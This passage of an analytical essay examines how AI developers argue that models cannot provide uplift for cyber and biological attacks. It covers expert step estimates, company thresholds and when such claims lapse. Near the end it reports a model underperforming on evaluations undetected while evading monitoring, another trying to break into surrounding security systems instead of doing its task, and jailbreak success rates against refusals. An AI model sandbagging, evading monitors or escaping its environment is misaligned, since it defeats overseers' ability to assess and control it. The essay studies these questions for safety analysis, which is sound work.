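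For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' success rates for steps were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also sometimes gave lower estimates for a more capable AI, which is inconsistent if that AI can do everything the less capable one can. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a value that was a third of the figure the researchers had provided for the case without AI.

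The researchers tested whether their reviewers were paying attention by falsifying three of twelve probabilities they sent to an expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person.

The simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of results. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, it appeared to reduce the harm. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages by removing some extreme values. The reductions are therefore poor evidence that AI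 makes these attacks less dangerous.

Across the scenarios, estimated success rates rose most for initial access, execution (running the attacker's code on the victim's system) and impact (the final damage, such as encrypting data). They also rose more for privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's powers) and lateral movement (spreading to other machines) than for the remaining steps. The pattern was inconsistent, though, and in some scenarios the rate for initial access fell.

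The figures for ransomware against small companies show how modest gains accumulate. The values with AI come from the simulated experts and are for a hypothetical model that can do every task in both of the study's benchmarks.

| Step | Most likely rate without AI | Most likely rate with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.28 |
| Execution | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
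| Lateral movement | 0.65 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| Impact | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| All five together | 0.11 | 0.23 | 2.07 |

No step's success rate rises by as much as 30%, but the chance of completing all five steps doubles. The attack has four other steps that can fail, but the researchers did not ask how AI would change them because attackers already complete each one at least 85% of the time.

The final ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, were very wide. For the AI of late 2025, the simulated chance of a successful ransomware attack was 0.4% to 15%, with a most likely value of 1.6%. For the hypothetical model, it was 1.3% to 18%, with a most likely value of 4.4%. Expected annual losses with the AI of late 2025 ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, a roughly 200-fold difference. The human experts predicted much larger increases in harm than the simulated ones, in some cases more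 than ten times as large.

Multiplying the most likely success rates for all the steps without AI gives 6.4%. When the ranges are wide and lopsided, the most likely value of a product can be far below the product of the most likely values, so a lower most likely value for the whole attack with AI doesn't show that AI makes the attack harder. A developer who reports one number should therefore explain how they calculated it, and a cautious safety case would use the upper end of the range. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

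### Why one attack got both 0.084 and 0.60

Anterola and colleagues found an unexplained gap between two figures for the chance of a takeover of a company's network, 8.4% and 60%. The 8.4% comes from these step estimates. The 60% comes from the later version of Mythos Preview, which completed AISI's 32-step range in 6 of 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues use the 60% figure in their estimate of total harm.

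With 0.60, the two kinds of attack on large companies in their model add about $18 billion of harm a year, but with 0.084 they would add about $2.5 billion.

Anterola and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a mismatch between scenarios. The step estimates describe ransomware against small companies, while the range simulates the takeover of a corporate network. AI helped most with initial access and execution in the ransomware scenario, but the main obstacles on the range were lateral movement and getting data out. When they tried different plausible success rates for those two steps, the product stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12. Certain success at both would raise it only to 0.15, so the mismatch in these two steps explains little of the gap.

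A more basic problem is that the borrowed rates are the cyber study's estimates for attackers without AI, while the range result measures what an AI model can do. The two figures therefore don't describe the same quantity. Several differences can be removed one at a time, using the study's estimates for an AI that can do every benchmark task:

| Figure | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Product of the steps, without AI | 0.084 |
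| Same steps, with AI | 0.17 |
| Leaving out initial access, which the range gives the model for free | 0.23 |
| Also leaving out the final ransomware step, which a takeover doesn't need | 0.27 |
| Mythos Preview on the range | 0.60 |

This rough calculation reduces the gap from a factor of seven to a little over two. The range also has no active defenders, whereas the experts had to allow for security software and staff who might notice the attack. Chance may account for some of the remaining gap, since six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%. The first version of the model succeeded in only three of ten runs.

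Other differences make the gap larger. Anterola and colleagues left out two steps that the cyber study included, and restoring them lowers the product without AI from 0.084 to 0.064. Elsewhere in their model, they assume that these attacks on large companies succeed 50% of the time without AI, which is about six times the 0.084 figure. However, they chose the 50% to fit an outside estimate of total cybercrime losses.

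The 0.084 figure leaves out the AI model's effect and the 0.60 figure leaves out the effect of defenders, so neither is a good estimate of how often a criminal with this model would succeed against a real company. For a safety case, 0.60 is the more cautious choice, but a developer could learn more by adding defenders to the range and recording the success rate at each step. The product of the step rates could then be compared directly with the overall success rate.

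### Why there is no such number for biology

Anterola and colleagues apply the same chain formula to biological attacks but decline to put numbers in it. In cybersecurity, researchers can check estimates against records of attacks and tests on cyber ranges. In biology, there have been almost no sophisticated attacks, nobody has observed how often a full attack succeeds, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate each stage, but they have no record of outcomes to check their estimates against. Biology also has no test of the whole chain, equivalent to a cyber range, that several groups have validated and current models have not mastered.

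Instead, they describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. Developers would have to act if the 90th percentile of the simulated increase exceeded a limit fixed in advance, such as a doubling of the chance of success. For this requirement to apply, the uplift would also have to be concentrated in the stages that depend on materials, equipment and practical skill, because gains in planning and research alone supposedly leave the overall chance unchanged.

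That last condition conflicts with the chain formula. If a model triples the chance of completing a planning stage, it triples the chance of completing the attack, and the same is true of a laboratory stage. The chance of a completed attack may still be tiny in absolute terms, which is a sound reason to worry less about planning. But a limit expressed as a ratio should count gains at every stage, or developers could reach the full permitted increase through uncounted stages alone.

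### Should experts estimate the whole outcome instead?

Given these problems, an analyst might do better to show experts the model and ask how likely the whole attack is to succeed. Experts can allow for things that a list of steps omits, including other routes, attackers who change their plans and defenders who respond. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* accepts that a detailed breakdown will inevitably miss some possibilities that an expert would have considered implicitly. It adds that experts may imagine different mechanisms for each step, so that their combined answers don't describe a coherent attack.

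Errors also accumulate in a long chain. If experts underestimate the chance of success at each of nine steps by 10%, the product is about 61% too low. Random errors would partly cancel out, unlike a bias shared across the steps. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the final risk, they disagree about how the steps fit together. An analyst who collects only the step estimates would decide that question for them without realizing it.

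*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* has some of these weaknesses. It assumes that defences stay the same while attackers adopt AI, and its method does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success. But a profitable attack would attract imitators, and heavy losses would lead companies to improve their security. A direct estimate could account for both effects if the experts thought of them.

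The argument for estimating each step separately is that narrower questions are easier to answer and check. An expert may have seen hundreds of attempts to gain administrator privileges but never an entire attack by a criminal with the latest AI. Two experts could both give the whole attack a 5% chance of success for incompatible reasons, and separate estimates would show where they disagree. Testers can also compare each estimate with a result on that step.

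A step-by-step inability argument needs a separate estimate for each step anyway. If an expert judges that a novice has a 1% chance of completing an attack with a model's help, the developer can't tell from that figure which step blocks the novice, whether a hired helper could remove the obstacle, or which new ability would make the estimate obsolete.

A developer can use both methods by asking one group of experts about the steps and another about the whole outcome, then comparing the answers. In cybersecurity, tests of complete chains provide a third figure, and incident records may eventually provide a fourth. Direct estimates are a weaker check in biology, because experts there have almost no completed attacks to base an overall judgement on. If the figures differ several-fold, the developer should look for missing routes, step success rates that ignore the earlier steps, and tests that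 describe a different attack. Until the developer finds the cause, the safety case should use the higher figure.

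## How AI companies state these claims, and when the claims lapse

AI companies publish thresholds, each describing a dangerous ability, and then announce whether a new model has reached one. They rarely set out an inability argument as a tree of claims. When a company says its model falls short of a threshold, the threshold's wording determines which actors, steps and baseline the claim covers.

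### What the thresholds name

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. System cards call these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High and a Critical threshold in each area it tracks. Anterola and colleagues reproduce the cyber wording of Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

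| Threshold | Actor | Steps | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a known weapon, and deploying it | None stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | All the work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | "Novice" with a basic relevant background | Creating a known threat | Tools of 2021 |
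| OpenAI, Critical (biology and chemistry) | An expert, or nobody | Developing a novel threat, or a full laboratory cycle without human help | None stated |
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | None stated | Whole operations, or finding and exploiting flaws | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Nobody, or someone who only sets a goal | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many systems, or whole novel attacks | None stated |
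| Google DeepMind, cyber | None stated | None stated | A world without generative AI |

Google DeepMind's biological threshold refers to "low to medium resourced actors". This describes attackers by what they can spend, while the lower thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI describe them by what they have studied. A biology graduate with no money and a moderately wealthy amateur could both fit the phrase, although they lack different steps.

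OpenAI's High threshold for cyber sounds most like a step claim, because it applies when a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". But it doesn't specify whose bottlenecks, and a step that holds up a small gang may be routine for a state. The word "scaling" is useful because it covers attackers who could already complete an attack and now do so more often, whom the step claims leave out. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues trace how it deferred the question in 2025 and dropped the category in February 2026, and it is still absent from the July version.

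Small differences in the verbs matter too. Anthropic's CB-1 requires help with deploying a weapon as well as making or obtaining it, whereas OpenAI's High threshold requires only help with creating one. A model that enabled novices to make a weapon but not to deploy it would reach OpenAI's threshold but might not reach Anthropic's. OpenAI also joins alternatives with "or", so to claim that a model falls short, it has to rule out every alternative, and the doubts about them add up.

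The size of the harm determines which routes belong on the list. OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model could open a route to a much smaller attack without reaching either threshold.

Anthropic has changed the actor in its higher threshold more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold about "moderately resourced state programs". A later version concerned moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company documents, the May 2026 revision replaced help for such teams with the ability to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it changes what a developer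 has to show. A model could meet the earlier standard of significant help by making every step somewhat easier, whereas it now has to supply everything the team would have needed the specialist for. A claim that a model is below CB-2 is therefore close to a blocking-step claim about one actor.

OpenAI's wording is older but may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the document by August. In September, it was still judging models by the 2025 wording for cyber.

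### From "not capable" to "cannot rule out"

In April 2025 OpenAI could still make the simplest kind of inability argument. It wrote in its framework that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but that it expected this to change soon.

In biology the change took months. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower biological threshold, though it had not established that it had. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the High level. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, and it treated that model and later ones as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that they could help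 a novice in the way the threshold describes.

Both companies let the claim lapse before anyone had shown it to be false, which is sensible when wrongly keeping the claim would do much more harm than wrongly dropping it. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards would do one unit of harm to a company, and that going without necessary ones would do a hundred units of harm to society. If the safeguards work, they are worth applying once the probability that the inability claim is false exceeds 1%. Trials and tests in biology rarely get that probability so low.

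The cyber claim lapsed differently. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. By September 1, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

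This time OpenAI had positive evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

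The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether the examples were enough to infer "many", and it chose the cautious answer. To argue that a model could *not* do this, a company would have to show it failing on a wide range of systems, which is much harder.

Anthropic still defends an inability claim about CB-2, but with declining confidence. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, it called the finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For Mythos 5.1, it held the finding "with some uncertainty". In November 2026, Anthropic again concluded that a new model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

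### The Mythos 5.1 card as an argument

The Mythos 5.1 card argues in a single sentence that rare expert talent is the limiting factor for novel weapons and that the model falls short of replacing it. Combined with the definitions in Anthropic's policy, this amounts to a blocking-step claim that a well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist could not do some of the specialist's work, even with the model.

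| Branch | What Anthropic says | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Routes and steps | The work runs from design to deployment | Judgement, set out in the policy |
| Actors | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Judgement about which teams are realistic |
| What the actor lacks | Scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" | Judgement |
| What the model supplies | Not enough to replace the specialist | Tests with people and automated tests |
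| Combination | The test results mean that the model is below CB-2 | Judgement, held "with some uncertainty" |

Most of the evidence is in one branch. For example, in the card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists expert red teaming, a trial in which people wrote a virology protocol, another trial based on a catastrophic scenario, and several automated tests. Anthropic lists only one of the automated tests as relevant to novel weapons. The others concern known weapons, where Anthropic already assumes that its models can help.

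The argument depends most on the branch about what the actor lacks, which has the least support. Experts may well be right that specialist knowledge is the main barrier, but nobody can responsibly test this by watching well-funded teams try to develop a novel weapon and recording where they get stuck. If some teams could succeed without a specialist, the model's inability to replace one would not stop them.

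A team might also hire the specialist. The policy describes the relevant experts as a small number, "e.g., hundreds". If there are 300 of them and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing to help, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the argument depends on recruitment being almost impossible, and a test of the model can't provide evidence about that.

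Anthropic also wrote in the Mythos 5 card that it thought the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet it placed the model below CB-2. Both statements can be true, because a model may speed up most of a team's work and still leave one step undone. But the team's chance of success may still rise considerably, and a threshold defined by full substitution doesn't reflect that increase.

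A different problem with OpenAI's recent tests is that the actor in the test doesn't match the actor in the threshold. In the exercise Turner describes, pandemic experts got only weak ideas for new threats out of GPT-6.2 Astra, but they were imitating a novice. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns whether a model can enable an *expert* to develop a novel threat, so this result is poor evidence that the model falls short of it.

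### What makes a valid claim lapse

A blocking-step claim can be true when a company publishes it and false a few months later, because a change has let the model supply more steps or left the attacker with fewer to supply. A developer could set a retesting trigger for each kind of change.

| Change | Effect on the argument | Possible trigger for a retest |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing or bigger budgets | Attackers can afford more attempts | A price cut, or a success rate that was still rising when testing stopped |
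| New tools, agent software or fine-tuning | The model completes steps it used to fail | Release of a tool or tuning service that testers did not use |
| Laboratory automation | The attacker needs less manual skill | A machine or service that performs the blocking step comes within the attacker's reach |
| Other AI models | Another model supplies the remaining step | A rival reports success on a proxy for the blocking step |
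| Undetected sandbagging | Earlier failures lose value as evidence | Signs of it in the same family of models |

A price cut is the easiest of these to overlook, because the model stays the same. If an attacker can afford 11 attempts at a step that the model completes 4% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 36%, which is below a threshold of 50%. If the price halves, the attacker can afford 22 attempts and the chance rises to 59%, so the model now supplies the step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, advertised a lower price than for the previous versions.

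Fine-tuning matters most if attackers can get the model itself. A company can refuse to offer fine-tuning on a model it hosts, but it can't stop people from fine-tuning a stolen or openly released copy. A claim about such a copy has to hold even after testers fine-tune the model for the step in question.

Only one threshold in the table, OpenAI's Critical level for biology, directly covers laboratory automation. It includes a model that can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention when connected to equipment. OpenAI's simulated laboratory test still has no threshold for concern, so no score on it would make the claim lapse.

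Sandbagging could undermine any negative result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that this happened under adversarial conditions and that Astra otherwise respected restrictions better than its predecessor. The result makes a clean monitoring record weaker evidence than before that a model failed because it lacked the ability, though it doesn't show that Astra hid any ability in ordinary tests. OpenAI's framework has a suitable rule for this, which is to find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could have scored.

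The companies' actual triggers depend mainly on their own releases. OpenAI measures its tracked abilities for each deployment covered by its framework, and reviews its categories periodically or when it learns something significant. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of other improvements. The current policy instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months. It also requires an additional analysis when Anthropic releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain other kinds.

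None of those additional triggers concerns events outside the company. If a rival released a model that supplied the specialist's work, or a laboratory service began to offer it, Anthropic's policy would not require a new analysis until the next Risk Report. A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so an outside change could go unanalyzed for up to about seven months.

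Anthropic had reasons for giving up the numbers. Its first policy required a sixfold buffer so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a threshold. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques. By basing the trigger on judgement, Anthropic at least acknowledges these limits, but outsiders can't easily check whether the company should have applied it.

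### What the safety case must argue instead

Once a step claim fails, the developer has to show that attackers cannot get the step from the model even though the model can do it. Let G(a) be the steps that actor a can get with the safeguards in place. The new claim is that M(a,r) ⊈ G(a) for every actor a and route r. This changes only the branch about what the model supplies, not those about routes, actors and missing steps. If an attacker steals the model or defeats the safeguards completely, G(a) equals U(a), and the attacker is no longer blocked.

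Anthropic's recommendations for the industry have this form. Once a model reaches CB-1, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using the developer's products or by stealing the model. For CB-2, the argument should also cover well-resourced attackers. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic does commit to at least its "ASL-3" protections at both thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls and security measures against theft.

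The step analysis helps a developer decide what to block. If an attacker lacks two steps that the model can do, reliably withholding either one stops the attacker, so safeguards can be narrower than a ban on a whole subject. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, but continued to bar work that could serve good or harmful ends, such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Such narrowing is safe only if each attacker needs at least one step in the blocked areas and cannot get it elsewhere.

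Repeated attempts also complicate evidence about safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds classifiers, later review and stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky. A safety case needs a figure for how well all these layers together stop an attacker who keeps trying and opens new accounts.

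At OpenAI's Critical level for cyber, the case also has to cover harm without a malicious user. A model that can carry out whole attacks without human help may do so by mistake or in pursuit of the wrong goal. In 56% of runs of a simulated test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did. OpenAI combines this evidence with monitoring that can stop a task, since a model that behaves well in a simulation may behave differently elsewhere.

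A company might instead argue that other models already supply the step, so its own adds little risk. Anthropic's policy permits this argument, but if it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company must describe how its models compare with its competitors' and get explicit approval from its board and from the trust that helps oversee it. Anthropic also promises to disclose when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. The argument concedes that the attacker may no longer be blocked, and defends the release on the ground that it adds little risk.

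The original inability evidence still matters after a company adds safeguards, because companies remove some safeguards for trusted customers. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The actor profile should therefore include a dishonest employee of an approved organisation. Against that person, the developer has to rely on vetting, monitoring, and whatever steps the model still cannot do.
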